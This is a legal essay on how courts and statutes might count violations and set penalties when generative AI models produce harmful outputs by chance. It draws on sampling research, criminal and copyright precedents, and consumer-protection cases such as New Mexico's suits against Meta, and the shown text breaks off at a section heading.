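# How to count violations when an AI model's harmful outputs are a matter of chance

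## Why a model that samples its answers has no obvious count of violations

Many laws set a penalty per violation, which is multiplied by the number of violations a court or agency finds. This works well for mislabelled crates, which an inspector can count, but badly for generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators. One flaw in such a model can lead to thousands of harmful answers, spread unevenly over its users, and the statute often leaves open whether the violation is the answer, the conversation, the person harmed or the flaw. The question is current because eight US states that sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026 want civil penalties, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*.

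### How a model samples an output

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities for the text with that token added, and this repeats until the answer ends. Early picks matter a great deal. If the answer to a dangerous question nearly always opens with an apology but opens with "Sure" once in a thousand times, the rest of the answer will tend to follow from whichever opening was picked. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so the same request gives a new picture each time.

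A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to changes in server load. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and a different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Engineers can write software that avoids this.

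The same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). Another language model, acting as a judge, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same label all 20 times. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Some of this variation came from the judge. For one model, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels was 32% with one judge and 27% with another. The models were also far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to those.

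Twenty tries will usually miss a rare harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times, without trick wordings (jailbreaks). Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when they took only the single answer built from the most probable tokens, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models they tried, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. So a model will occasionally give a harmful answer to many of the questions it appears to refuse.

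In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how any single output either shows the bad behaviour or doesn't, but each query has a probability of producing it, anywhere from zero to one. Even small probabilities matter when there are enough queries. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model would produce an average of one harmful output a day, and at least one on about 63% of days.

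A legal count needs something to count, which could be either the model's probabilities of giving particular answers or the answers drawn from those probabilities. The developer shapes the probabilities, but the answers also depend on how many people ask, what they ask, how often they ask again, and luck.

### The candidate units

An output is one response that a model produces by sampling. It is usually part of a conversation, and the user may have many conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public on five chatbot platforms, with 660,293 turns in total, or about 4.6 per conversation. A commercial moderation tool flagged the chatbot's side as toxic in 3.2% of turns and 5.8% of conversations. Toxic is not the same as illegal, but both percentages describe the same text, and neither is more correct.

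The gap can be wider between messages and users. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Those are signs of trouble in the user, and they do not tell us how often ChatGPT answered badly.)

Days and model versions do not fit into this nesting, because a conversation can run past midnight and an update can replace the model partway through it.

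The unit of violation is whatever the law counts once for each penalty or award. The simplest candidate is the output, because each output is a fresh draw that puts new content into the world and can do its own damage. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images it posted in nine days were sexualized images of women. Deleting one such image does not prevent the next. Counting outputs still requires a definition of which ones qualify. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included images of men and children and estimated a total of about three million.

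One reason to count violations by conversation is that an output may have no clear meaning by itself. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI points out that a request can look ordinary alone but quite different after earlier signs of distress. ChatGPT's safeguards can also weaken as a chat goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that goes against those safeguards. The failure in that case is the whole exchange. Counting each output separately would also make the total depend on accidents, such as whether the user pressed the button for another answer.

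OpenAI also says in its post on context that some risks emerge only across separate conversations, which is an argument for counting users. Harm builds up in a person, and someone who received four bad answers in two chats is still one injured person. But users can be hard to count. The public chat logs that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses identify a user only by a scrambled internet address, so a family sharing one connection may be counted as one person, and a commuter who uses two connections may be counted as two. A company can count users more accurately if its customers log in.

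Sometimes the affected person never used the system. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos that has since closed. At its peak in 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, or about eleven videos per person. A count of users there would cover the people who made or watched the videos, rather than the injured people who appear in them. For sexual images, voice clones and false statements about real people, the third party depicted is a serious candidate for the unit to count.

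Counting violations by the day is practical because nobody needs to read a chat log. The count depends only on when the problem began and ended, so it reflects how long the company let it continue. California's AI Transparency Act, which requires certain disclosures in AI-generated content, uses this method. *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts as a separate violation.

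Finally, a violation could be a policy failure, meaning one defect or decision in a system's design, training or safeguards that leads to many harmful outputs. The argument for counting failures is that they are what the developer actually did. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge. On January 8, X restricted image creation to users who pay for certain features, and the number of images dropped sharply. A single decision about access affected a very large number of outputs. The drawback is that one failure counts as one violation whether it harms ten people or ten million.

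### A chatbot with 10,000 harmful outputs

An invented case shows how much the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. In 30 days, a chatbot serves 1,000,000 users. Each user has 10 conversations of 5 outputs each, for a total of 10 million conversations and 50 million outputs. One policy failure produces 10,000 harmful outputs across 4,000 conversations with 2,500 users, with at least one harmful output every day. The law sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

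| Unit of violation | Number affected | Share of all such units | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10,000 | 0.02% | $10 million |
| Conversation | 4,000 | 0.04% | $4 million |
| User | 2,500 | 0.25% | $2.5 million |
| Day | 30 | 100% | $30,000 |
| Policy failure | 1 | no rate | $1,000 |

The largest bill is ten thousand times the smallest, on identical facts. (Third parties have no row because their number depends on whom the outputs depict, which no count of users or conversations reveals.)

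The third column gives the violation rate, which is the share of outputs, conversations or users with at least one harmful output. This rate falls as the penalty rises, and counting by output gives the lowest rate and the highest penalty. A developer therefore has reason to quote rates per output in its safety reports but argue in court for counting policy failures. A regulator has the opposite incentives, and both can act on them without saying anything false.

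Luck has a fairly small effect on the $10 million. The overall rate is one harmful output in 5,000, and if every output carried that risk independently, chance would typically move the monthly total of harmful outputs by only about 100 in either direction. Real harmful outputs tend to cluster in the same prompts, conversations and users (here there are 2.5 for each affected conversation), so real totals vary more. But for a service of this size, the choice of unit still matters far more than chance.

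Chance matters a lot for a small service. A chatbot with the same flaw but only 5,000 outputs a month will, again assuming independence, produce no harmful outputs in about 37% of months. If violations are counted by output, it owes $1,000 in an average month and often nothing, while the large service owes $10 million for an identical mistake. Someone who thinks penalties should follow harm will find that correct, but someone who thinks they should follow carelessness will not, because sampling lets equally careless services cause different amounts of harm.

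### Penalties, damages and two kinds of duty

Disputes over a penalty like this tend to mix up whether anyone broke the law, how many times, and how much is owed for each violation. A single harmful answer may establish a violation without settling how many there were. The count and the penalty per violation are especially easy to confuse because they are multiplied to give the total. In the example, $1,000 per output, $2,500 per conversation and $4,000 per user all come to $10 million. If the statute lets the court adjust the penalty per violation, a high count need not lead to a ruinous total. If the statute fixes that amount, the court can lower the total only by lowering the count, so an argument about the meaning of "violation" may really be about the size of the total.

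The price of a violation takes two main forms. A civil penalty goes to a public authority. One federal wildlife regulation, 50 C.F.R. § 11.31, defines it in a typical way, as a penalty that has an amount or maximum set by federal law and that an agency assesses or enforces through an administrative proceeding or a civil suit. Statutory damages go to a private claimant, who can recover a sum fixed by law without proving the size of the loss. That suits chatbot cases, since the harm from a bad conversation is hard to value in dollars. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), another law firm's survey, reports that California's law on companion chatbots lets people injured by a violation claim actual damages or statutory damages of $1,000 per violation.

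Who sues also affects what gets counted. A user suing over her own four harmful outputs would recover $4,000 if the unit is the output and $1,000 if it is the user. An attorney general would normally count violations affecting all users.

The count also depends on what the law requires. Some duties concern outputs, such as a duty not to produce a certain kind of image or a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine. A single bad output can breach such a duty, however careful the developer was. If the law makes no allowance for care, almost any popular chatbot will eventually produce a violation, because the probability of a bad output never quite reaches zero. With 50 million outputs a month, even a one-in-a-million risk per output leads to about 50 harmful ones.

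Other duties concern the system, and require companies to assess risks, install safeguards, publish a safety plan or report incidents. The UK's Online Safety Act works largely this way for the services it covers. Providers must assess and reduce the risk of harm to users. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the regulator can fine platforms that fail in their duties, and notes that some chatbots fall outside the Act. The measures Ofcom has proposed include a named person accountable for compliance, a properly staffed moderation team and a usable complaints process. A company that lacked all of these would be in breach even in a month when its chatbot happened to produce nothing harmful.

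New York has examples of both. Its 2025 law on AI companions, as Cooley describes it, requires providers to have measures that detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts, which is a duty about the system. It also requires them to refer those users to crisis services and to disclose that the companion is not human, duties a provider can violate separately for each user. The state's separate law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly imposes duties about the system. Its penalty clause, *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, so the things to count are documents and reports.

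Under a system duty, harmful outputs are evidence of a breach. Ten thousand of them may be strong evidence that a developer skipped its testing, but that is still one violation unless the statute counts violations another way, such as by the day.

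## Finding the unit in the words of the statute

When a legislature states the unit, as California did by counting each day, nobody needs to argue about it. More often, the statute forbids something, sets a penalty for "each violation" and leaves a court to work out how many there were. Criminal lawyers call what counts as one violation the unit of prosecution. Much of the law on it comes from criminal cases, and judges use similar methods for civil penalties and, with some changes, for statutory damages.

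### How to read for the unit

A reader can look for the unit in five steps.

1. Find the verb. It describes what a defendant must do, or fail to do, to break the law: *cut*, *transport*, *file*, *provide*.
2. Find the object of the verb, and check whether one of them is enough for a complete violation.
3. Find the person the duty protects, and ask whether the defendant must do something different for each such person.
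4. Look for counting words such as "each", "any one" or "per", in the duty and in the penalty clause, and note which noun they go with. "Each violation" only repeats the question.
5. Compare the neighbouring clauses. If Congress counted bank accounts in one clause and left them out of the next, a court will usually assume it meant to.

If more than one reading survives, a court will often pick the one with fewer violations, under a principle called the rule of lenity.

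A hypothetical statute might say "No operator shall provide a user with instructions for self-harm" and set a penalty of $1,000 for each violation. The verb is *provide*, its object is *instructions*, and the duty protects a user. One set of instructions given to one user completes the violation, so the output looks like the natural unit. But if the user asks the chatbot to shorten its answer and it does, it is unclear from the clause whether she has received one set of instructions or two.

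### When "any" means each

The U.S. Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about the word "any". *Ebeling v. Morgan* (1915) concerned a man who had cut open mail bags in a railway postal car. The law punished anyone who cut "any mail bag" with intent to steal. Ebeling pleaded guilty to six counts, one for each bag, and was sentenced to fifteen years in prison. After serving three years, the sentence for one bag, he asked to be released, arguing that the whole episode was one offence.

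The court refused. Justice Day wrote that the crime was complete each time Ebeling cut a bag, whatever he did to the others. He also applied a test based on evidence, noting that proof that Ebeling cut one bag would not have proved that he cut the next.

Day contrasted this with offences that are continuous by nature. In an old English case about Sunday trading, Lord Mansfield had held that a tailor who works on a Sunday commits one offence, however many stitches he sews. The law forbade exercising a trade on that day, and each stitch was only part of doing so.

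A statute's verb can also split a single plan into many violations. *In re Henry* (1887), a mail fraud case, involved a law against posting or collecting a letter to further a fraudulent scheme. The defendant argued that all his offences within six months deserved only one punishment. The court disagreed because the law forbade each use of the post, not the scheme itself. In 1916 it repeated that a legislature may make each posting a separate offence (both opinions are on Justia). A policy failure is in some ways like Henry's scheme, and the outputs are like his letters.

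The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Bell v. United States* (1955). A federal law made it a crime to transport "any woman or girl" across state lines for prostitution. Bell had taken two women on the same trip in the same vehicle, and the trial court gave him two consecutive terms of two and a half years. The Supreme Court counted one offence. Justice Frankfurter conceded that a lawyer could reasonably argue for either reading. He wrote that Congress could have made each woman a separate unit, and that it had no trouble saying so when it chose to. Because it had not said so here, the Court resolved the doubt in Bell's favour. Justice Minton, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the law protected each woman individually and objected that the majority had made things easier for anyone who transported women by the busload.

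The phrases "any mail bag" and "any woman or girl" are too alike to explain the different results, but the verbs offer a better explanation. Ebeling had to cut again for every bag, while Bell made one trip however many people were in the car. Frankfurter did not give this explanation, and he warned against matching up decisions made under different statutes, so it is a way to frame an argument rather than a rule.

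The words of the statute do not always settle how many violations occurred. In *McCray v. U.S.* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court justice asked whether a man who keeps urging the same woman to travel for prostitution induces her once or many times. The same question arises when a chatbot sends one user forty messages encouraging her to harm herself.

### Reports and bank accounts

Many AI statutes require a developer to file or publish something. The closest precedent for those is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Alexandru Bittner failed for five years to file the required annual report on his foreign bank accounts. Each non-wilful violation carried a maximum penalty of $10,000. The government counted one violation for each of the 272 accounts across the five reports and sought $2.72 million. Bittner counted one violation for each report, which made his maximum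 $50,000, and the Court agreed with him by five votes to four.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the clause that creates the duty, which requires people to file reports and does not contain the word "account". A person either files a proper report or does not, so in his view a report with ten mistakes is one violation, as is a report with one. He then noted that Congress had tied some penalties for wilful violations to the balance in a particular account. The clause that set the penalty for non-wilful violations like Bittner's did not mention accounts, and Gorsuch took the omission as deliberate.

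He also thought counting accounts would lead to odd results. Someone who innocently failed to report a single account holding $10 million would owe at most $10,000, while someone who made the same mistake with twelve accounts holding $10,001 in total could owe $120,000.

In dissent, Justice Barrett pointed to an odd result of the majority's count, under which a person who hides 100 accounts faces the same maximum penalty as a person who hides one. She read the law as requiring a report of each relationship with a foreign bank, and the annual form as only the means of making those reports. If the Treasury had asked for a separate form for each account, she wrote, Bittner could hardly have denied committing 272 violations.

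That last point matters for AI rules that rely on incident reports. Suppose a developer must file one safety report a year and leaves 10,000 harmful outputs out of it. On Gorsuch's reasoning, this is one violation. If the developer must instead report each incident separately, the same omissions could count as thousands of violations. The agency that designs the form may therefore determine the number of violations. The majority in *Bittner* did not decide whether the Treasury had that power.

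### One hazard, many people

In *Reich v. Arcadian Corporation* (1997), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to count one violation per person, even though the duty at issue was to keep people safe. A reactor at a fertiliser plant in Louisiana had exploded, exposing 87 workers to flying debris, burns and toxic gas. Federal law requires an employer to provide "each of his employees" with a workplace free from recognised hazards. The Labor Department issued 87 citations of $50,000 each, identical except for the worker's name, for a total of $4.35 million. The maximum for a single violation was $70,000.

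Judge Stewart, writing for the court, counted one violation. To win such a case, the department has to prove that a serious hazard existed, but not that it reached any particular worker, so Stewart reasoned that the unit of violation is the hazard. He took the words "each of his employees" to mean that the duty covers everyone, including workers who are unusually vulnerable. A department official had admitted that the company needed to correct the condition once, not 87 times. The department objected that $70,000 would not deter a large employer, and Stewart answered that it should raise that concern with Congress.

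The number of workers could still affect the size of the penalty, up to the maximum, because the commission that sets these penalties can consider how many people a hazard exposed when it decides how serious the violation was. But exposing more people does not add violations.

Stewart also accepted that violations could be counted per worker where the duty concerns an individual, as with a failure to train someone or to remove someone from danger. The commission's chairman, who had dissented from its decision in the case, pointed out that it had already upheld per-worker citations under some specific safety standards. He thought the answer depended on the wording of each provision.

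The Fifth Circuit returned to the question in *Chao v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission*, a case about asbestos removal. According to a summary by ICW Group, an insurer, the employer had given eleven workers neither respirators nor training. The court counted the missing respirators as one violation. Missing training could in theory be a separate violation for each worker if their needs differed, but these eleven all needed the same training, so the court counted that as one violation too.

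The Labor Department responded with a 2008 regulation, 29 C.F.R. § 1910.9, that makes providing protective equipment and training a separate duty toward each employee, so each failure may be a separate violation. The department writes the specific standards and could change their wording, but it could not rewrite the general duty at issue in *Arcadian*, which is in the statute.

### When doubt remains

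Under the rule of lenity, courts give the benefit of the doubt to whoever would suffer the penalty. Frankfurter used it in *Bell* to shorten a prison sentence. Gorsuch argued in *Bittner* that it applies to civil penalties as well. He thought the case for it was especially strong there because the government had not given people fair warning that it would count accounts, and because the word "violation" also appeared in the neighboring criminal penalties, so the same count would apply to them. For a wilful offender with Bittner's five reports and 272 accounts, counting by account would raise the maximum from 25 years in prison to 1,360.

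However, only Justice Jackson joined that part of the opinion. The rest of the majority joined only the parts based on the statute's text and context. A company facing a civil penalty can therefore cite lenity but should not rely on it.

A court applying lenity can also choose only among readings that the words allow. If the clause in the running example could mean either an output or a conversation, lenity cuts the penalty from $10 million to $4 million. It cuts the penalty to $1,000 only if the clause could also mean the policy failure.

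Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. It was available when the Fifth Circuit decided *Arcadian*, but the judges found the statute clear and did not need it. An agency's public statements can still weaken its case. In *Bittner*, the government had issued letters, instructions and fact sheets that described a single $10,000 penalty for failing to file, and Gorsuch held the inconsistency against it. Barrett replied that other official guidance had supported counting accounts. A regulator that intends to count outputs should say so in its first guidance and keep its later guidance consistent.

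### The readings applied to 10,000 harmful outputs

The table shows how the total penalty in the running example changes with the wording of the duty. The duties are invented, and the referral duty assumes that all 2,500 affected users were at risk and that none got a referral.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Likely unit | Violations | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not generate any harmful output | *Ebeling* | Output | 10,000 | $10 million |
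| Do not hold a harmful conversation with any user | *Bell* | Conversation | 4,000 | $4 million |
| Refer each user at risk to help suited to that user | The exception in *Arcadian* | User | 2,500 | $2.5 million |
| Provide each user with a service free from known hazards | *Arcadian* | Hazard | 1 | $1,000 |
| File a complete safety report each month | *Bittner* | Report | 1 | $1,000 |

Counting by conversation needs the most argument. A conversation resembles Bell's trip because it is a single transaction, and its several harmful outputs correspond to Bell's two passengers. But a developer could say that running a chatbot is more like the tailor's Sunday work, and that the whole month of service was one continuous offence. The verb *hold* makes this harder to argue than *operate* would. *Bell* fits more closely when a single output harms several people, as when an image generator puts two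 real people into one fake nude.

Breaches of the referral duty could also count as a single violation. If every user at risk should have seen the same hotline number, the developer can compare them to the eleven asbestos workers, who all needed the same training. The word "suited" is in the table to prevent that argument.

None of these precedents involved chance. Ebeling decided to cut each bag, and the law required that he intend to steal each time. Bittner could have counted his own accounts before he filed. A developer makes no decision about any particular output, which weakens the comparison with *Ebeling* and gives the developer a better argument about fair warning. That argument has limits, because a developer that has tested its model can predict the total fairly well on a service as large as the one in the running example. If it releases the model anyway, it has accepted roughly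 that number of harmful outputs.

Day's evidence test works when someone proves each violation separately, as the prosecution could with numbered mail pouches. The test is harder for a regulator to use on 50 million outputs, because the regulator may have to check a sample and estimate the total from it. The same evidence would then support all 10,000 violations, and the developer could reply that the regulator had proved one flaw and estimated how often it occurred.

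The comparison with *Arcadian* suits harms that occur by chance better, since a flaw in a model is a hazard even in a month when it harms nobody. But hazards are harder to count in a model than in *Arcadian*, where the reactor was a single object with a leaking liner. A model that gives dangerous advice about both medicines and suicide may have one flaw or two, and fixing both problems with a single round of retraining doesn't prove they were the same flaw.

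### Two units in one copyright statute

US copyright law uses two units, sometimes in the same lawsuit. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, an owner who chooses statutory damages gets one award for all infringements of "any one work" in the case. The award is normally between $750 and $30,000, but it can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful or fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

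In *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, Graham (2023) gives the example of someone who illegally downloads "Stairway to Heaven" and sends it to ten friends. That person owes one award because there is one song. The film and radio industries had worried about paying for every act of infringement, and a Senate report from 1975 confirms that the number of acts does not matter.

The count then depends on what "work" means. Graham reports that the federal appeals courts disagree about whether someone who downloads all nine songs on an album has infringed nine works or one. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, but it does not say when a group of songs is a compilation. *Infringement Episodes* (Shisha, 2024) describes a case about stock photographs for phone books in which the owner wanted to count 10,411 photos, but the court counted 178 collections. Counting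 photos would have raised the award from $123,000 to at least $1.5 million.

Section 1203, by contrast, lets a copyright owner recover between $2,500 and $25,000 for "each violation" of section 1202, and does not limit the owner to one award per work. Section 1202 protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name and its copyright notice. It forbids people to remove this information intentionally, or to distribute a work knowing that someone has removed it.

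The leading case on what that means is *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. Valencia McClatchey had photographed the smoke cloud from the crash of United Flight 93 on September 11, 2001. She claimed that an Associated Press (AP) photographer took a picture of her print and cropped out her title and copyright notice, and that AP then sent the picture to its photo service's 1,147 subscribers. She wanted an award for each subscriber, which would have totaled between $2.9 million and $28.7 million. AP said there were at most two violations, one for removing the notice and one for distributing the picture.

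McClatchey's lawyers made a strong objection to AP's count in *Ms. McClatchey's Response to Defendant's Motion in Limine* (2007). They argued that if the number of recipients does not matter, a violator would do best to send the picture to as many people as possible at once. They saw no reason why sending it to 1,147 organisations at the same time should cost less than sending it to them a few seconds apart.

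Judge McVerry nevertheless sided with AP before trial. He declined to borrow the single award from section 504(c), because Congress had not put those words in section 1203. He also rejected a comparison with satellite piracy, where the statute expressly makes each illegal device a separate violation. He relied instead on the purpose of statutory damages. They can give the owner a windfall, and he did not think Congress wanted its size to be unrelated to the defendant's conduct. He concluded that "each violation" means each act by the defendant that breaks the law. AP had sent the picture to its subscribers once, so that was one violation. With the removal as a second violation, McClatchey could recover at most $50,000. He suggested that an owner whose picture goes to a very large audience will probably do better by claiming actual damages.

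In *Stockwire Research Group, Inc. v. Lebed*, the court observed that Congress had not defined "each violation", and it followed McVerry. It awarded $75,000, three times the maximum for one violation, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Stockwire Research Group, Inc. et al. v. Lebed et al* (2008). Both units were used in a case that the photographer Daniel Morel won against two photo agencies. Loeb & Loeb's *Agence France Presse v. Morel* (2014) reports that the jury awarded him the maximum of $1.2 million for eight photographs, or $150,000 each, and also found 16 violations of the rules on copyright management information.

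### One article, reproduced 1,000 times

Suppose a model reproduces the same news article for 1,000 users, leaving out the author's name and the copyright notice, and that the developer is liable. Under section 504(c) the publisher gets one award, normally $750 to $30,000, just as it would for a single output. If each of the 1,000 outputs had instead reproduced a different article, the publisher could claim up to 1,000 awards, or $750,000 to $30 million. The developer might reply that articles from one newspaper form a compilation and count as one work.

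The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn notes an exception for a company that distributes infringing material, which can face several awards for one work if the retailers it supplied are also defendants. McVerry gave McClatchey a single award partly because she had sued only AP. A publisher might therefore also sue businesses that republished the chatbot's copies.

Under section 1203, counting by recipient gives damages of $2.5 million to $25 million. If a court counts acts, as McVerry did, the total depends on what the developer's act was. McVerry wrote that AP would commit a violation each time it wrongly distributed a photograph to its subscribers. AP sent one picture to everyone at the same moment, whereas the model generated 1,000 responses to 1,000 requests at different times, which favours counting all 1,000. The developer would answer that it acted only once, when it stripped out the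 notice while preparing the training data or when it released the model. One act would cost it $2,500 to $25,000.

McVerry's reasoning helps the developer more than his rule does. He did not want damages to grow independently of the defendant's conduct, and a developer whose traffic doubles may be doing nothing differently. But if the developer keeps the model running after learning about the problem, each further day or output is easier to treat as a new act.

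Section 1202 may not apply to some of these outputs. It requires intent or knowledge, and a model that happens to drop the author's name in one sample has neither. The publisher would have to show that the developer had that intent or knowledge, for example by proving that the developer removed the notices on purpose.

Counting works can give a very different number from counting outputs. If all 10,000 harmful outputs in the running example reproduced the same article, section 504(c) would allow one award, but if each reproduced a different article, the awards would total at least $7.5 million.

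### Pricing by the work, and the case for grouping

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows what counting by the work means for an AI company. Authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over pirated copies of books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, which implies roughly 500,000 works. The payment per work is four times the usual minimum under section 504(c) and one-fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement does not bind other courts. It also concerned books that the company had copied, not text that its models produced, so the parties could count titles on a list regardless of how often people had used Claude.

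Shisha thinks counting each infringed work separately leads to absurd totals and wants Congress to replace this method. A Minnesota woman who shared 24 songs faced a minimum of $18,000, although a judge put their value at about $54. A jury ordered another file-sharer to pay $675,000 for 30 songs. Shisha would let courts give a single award for an "infringement episode", a chain of related acts that form one larger event, however many works it involves. Judges would consider when and where the acts took place, whether they belonged to a common plan, whether the evidence for one infringement also proves another, and how the award would affect the defendant.

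Shisha argues that judges can manage this because they already decide whether several acts belong together in other areas of law. New Jersey courts do so when deciding whether someone faces a second trial for the same offence, and federal courts do so when deciding whether several parties can join one lawsuit. But another of Shisha's examples, from immigration law, suggests the results would be hard to predict. The government can deport some immigrants for two serious crimes unless both were part of a "single scheme". Some appeals courts count two crimes committed days apart under one plan as a single scheme. Others require the crimes to happen at one time, with no real break between them. A month of copying by a chatbot could be one episode under the first approach and thousands under the second.

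Grouping would also help large companies more than the individuals in Shisha's examples. If a court had treated the copying in *Bartz* as one episode and given one award, it could have ordered at most $150,000, or about 30 cents per book. The authors could still have claimed their actual losses, but they would have had to prove them. Because the proposal leaves the choice to the judge, a court could refuse to group infringements on that scale, so the developer could not know before trial whether it owed one award or half a million awards.

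## Counting under consumer protection law, where the statute says only "each violation"

Every US state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an attorney general who wins a case can usually ask for a civil penalty for each violation. Legislatures wrote these laws to cover almost any business, so the laws forbid deception in general terms and rarely define a single violation. A misleading advertisement could count as one violation, or as one for each copy, reader or false claim. Courts have picked different units depending on how the deception reached people and what the state could prove.

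### Letters, customers and brochures

The publisher of *Reader's Digest* agreed to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that barred it from using or distributing imitation checks and similar items in its sweepstakes. It then mailed almost 18 million promotions containing "travel checks" and "cash-convertible bonds". The law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of the order. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), the company argued that each bulk mailing was one violation, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, counted each letter as a separate violation.

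The court thought that a $10,000 penalty for a mailing to millions of people would be just another cost of running the promotion. (Judge Stewart rejected a similar argument about deterrence in *Arcadian* sixteen years later.) Counting letters raised the maximum penalty to about $179 billion. But the trial judge had set the penalty at $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter, and the Third Circuit upheld that. The statute set no minimum, so the judge could accept a very large count and still choose a moderate total. He could consider the company's good faith, its ability to pay, what it had gained, the harm to the public and the need to uphold the FTC's authority.

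*People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973) was a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers. California's Supreme Court held that the number of violations depends on how many people the sellers lied to, however many lies each person heard.

This is harder to apply to an advertisement, because nobody keeps a list of its readers. A California appeals court held in *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979) that each publication of a newspaper advertisement is at least one violation, and that the state can add one for each person who read the advertisement or responded by buying the product or asking about it.

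In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), another California appeals court approved counting violations by the number of communications. The company sold pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, with instructions and brochures that misled doctors and patients about its risks. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations under two overlapping statutes and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. The appeals court removed about $42 million of this, which was for conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had evidence of how many conversations took place but had not proved what the representatives said.

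A chatbot's outputs resemble those conversations more than they resemble the brochures. Every copy of a brochure has the same words, so a state that proves one copy misleading has proved that all of them are. Because a chatbot's outputs vary, the state may need evidence of what each one contained. It is more likely to get that evidence than California was, because chatbot companies often keep logs.

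### 37,500 teenagers, counted twice

New Mexico took Meta to trial twice in 2026, both times in the same court under the Unfair Practices Act. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026).

In the first trial, which concerned child safety, jurors found in March that Meta had misled the public about risks to children on its platforms. They also found that it had engaged in "unconscionable" practices, meaning it took grossly unfair advantage of people's inexperience or lack of knowledge. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) quotes the instruction for counting the violations. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because they had not been properly informed of its risks,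 or would not have used it if they had known.

The unit was therefore a person whose choice depended on the missing information, so a teenager who knew the risks and used Instagram anyway would not count.

The state proposed a much simpler count. According to Quartz, the state took 208,000 monthly teenage users, a figure it said came from Meta, and applied the $5,000 penalty to each user once for each type of violation, for a total of about $2.08 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, objected that the state had brought no damages expert to explain its number. The state's lawyer, Linda Singer, called the numbers conservative. The jury's eventual figure was about a quarter of the state's teenagers, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*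 (2026).

Both had a point. The state's figure assumed that every teenage user would have left if properly informed, which is unlikely. But a monthly figure leaves out teenagers who used the platform in earlier years and have since turned 18. An expert witness testified that Instagram averaged 180,116 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, and more teenagers than that must have used it over those seven years.

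The jurors settled on 37,500 teenagers, about 18% of the state's figure. Linda Payton, a juror, told reporters that they had compromised on how many teenagers Meta's platforms affected but had chosen the maximum penalty because she thought each child was worth it, according to Newsday (2026). They counted each teenager once for the misleading statements and once for the unconscionable practices, which made 75,000 violations and a penalty of $375 million.

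A compromise like this is hard to check. If the jurors had settled on 50,000 teenagers instead, Meta would have owed $125 million more. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid kept the penalty and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address harms to young people. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### How another jury reached 43,899,720

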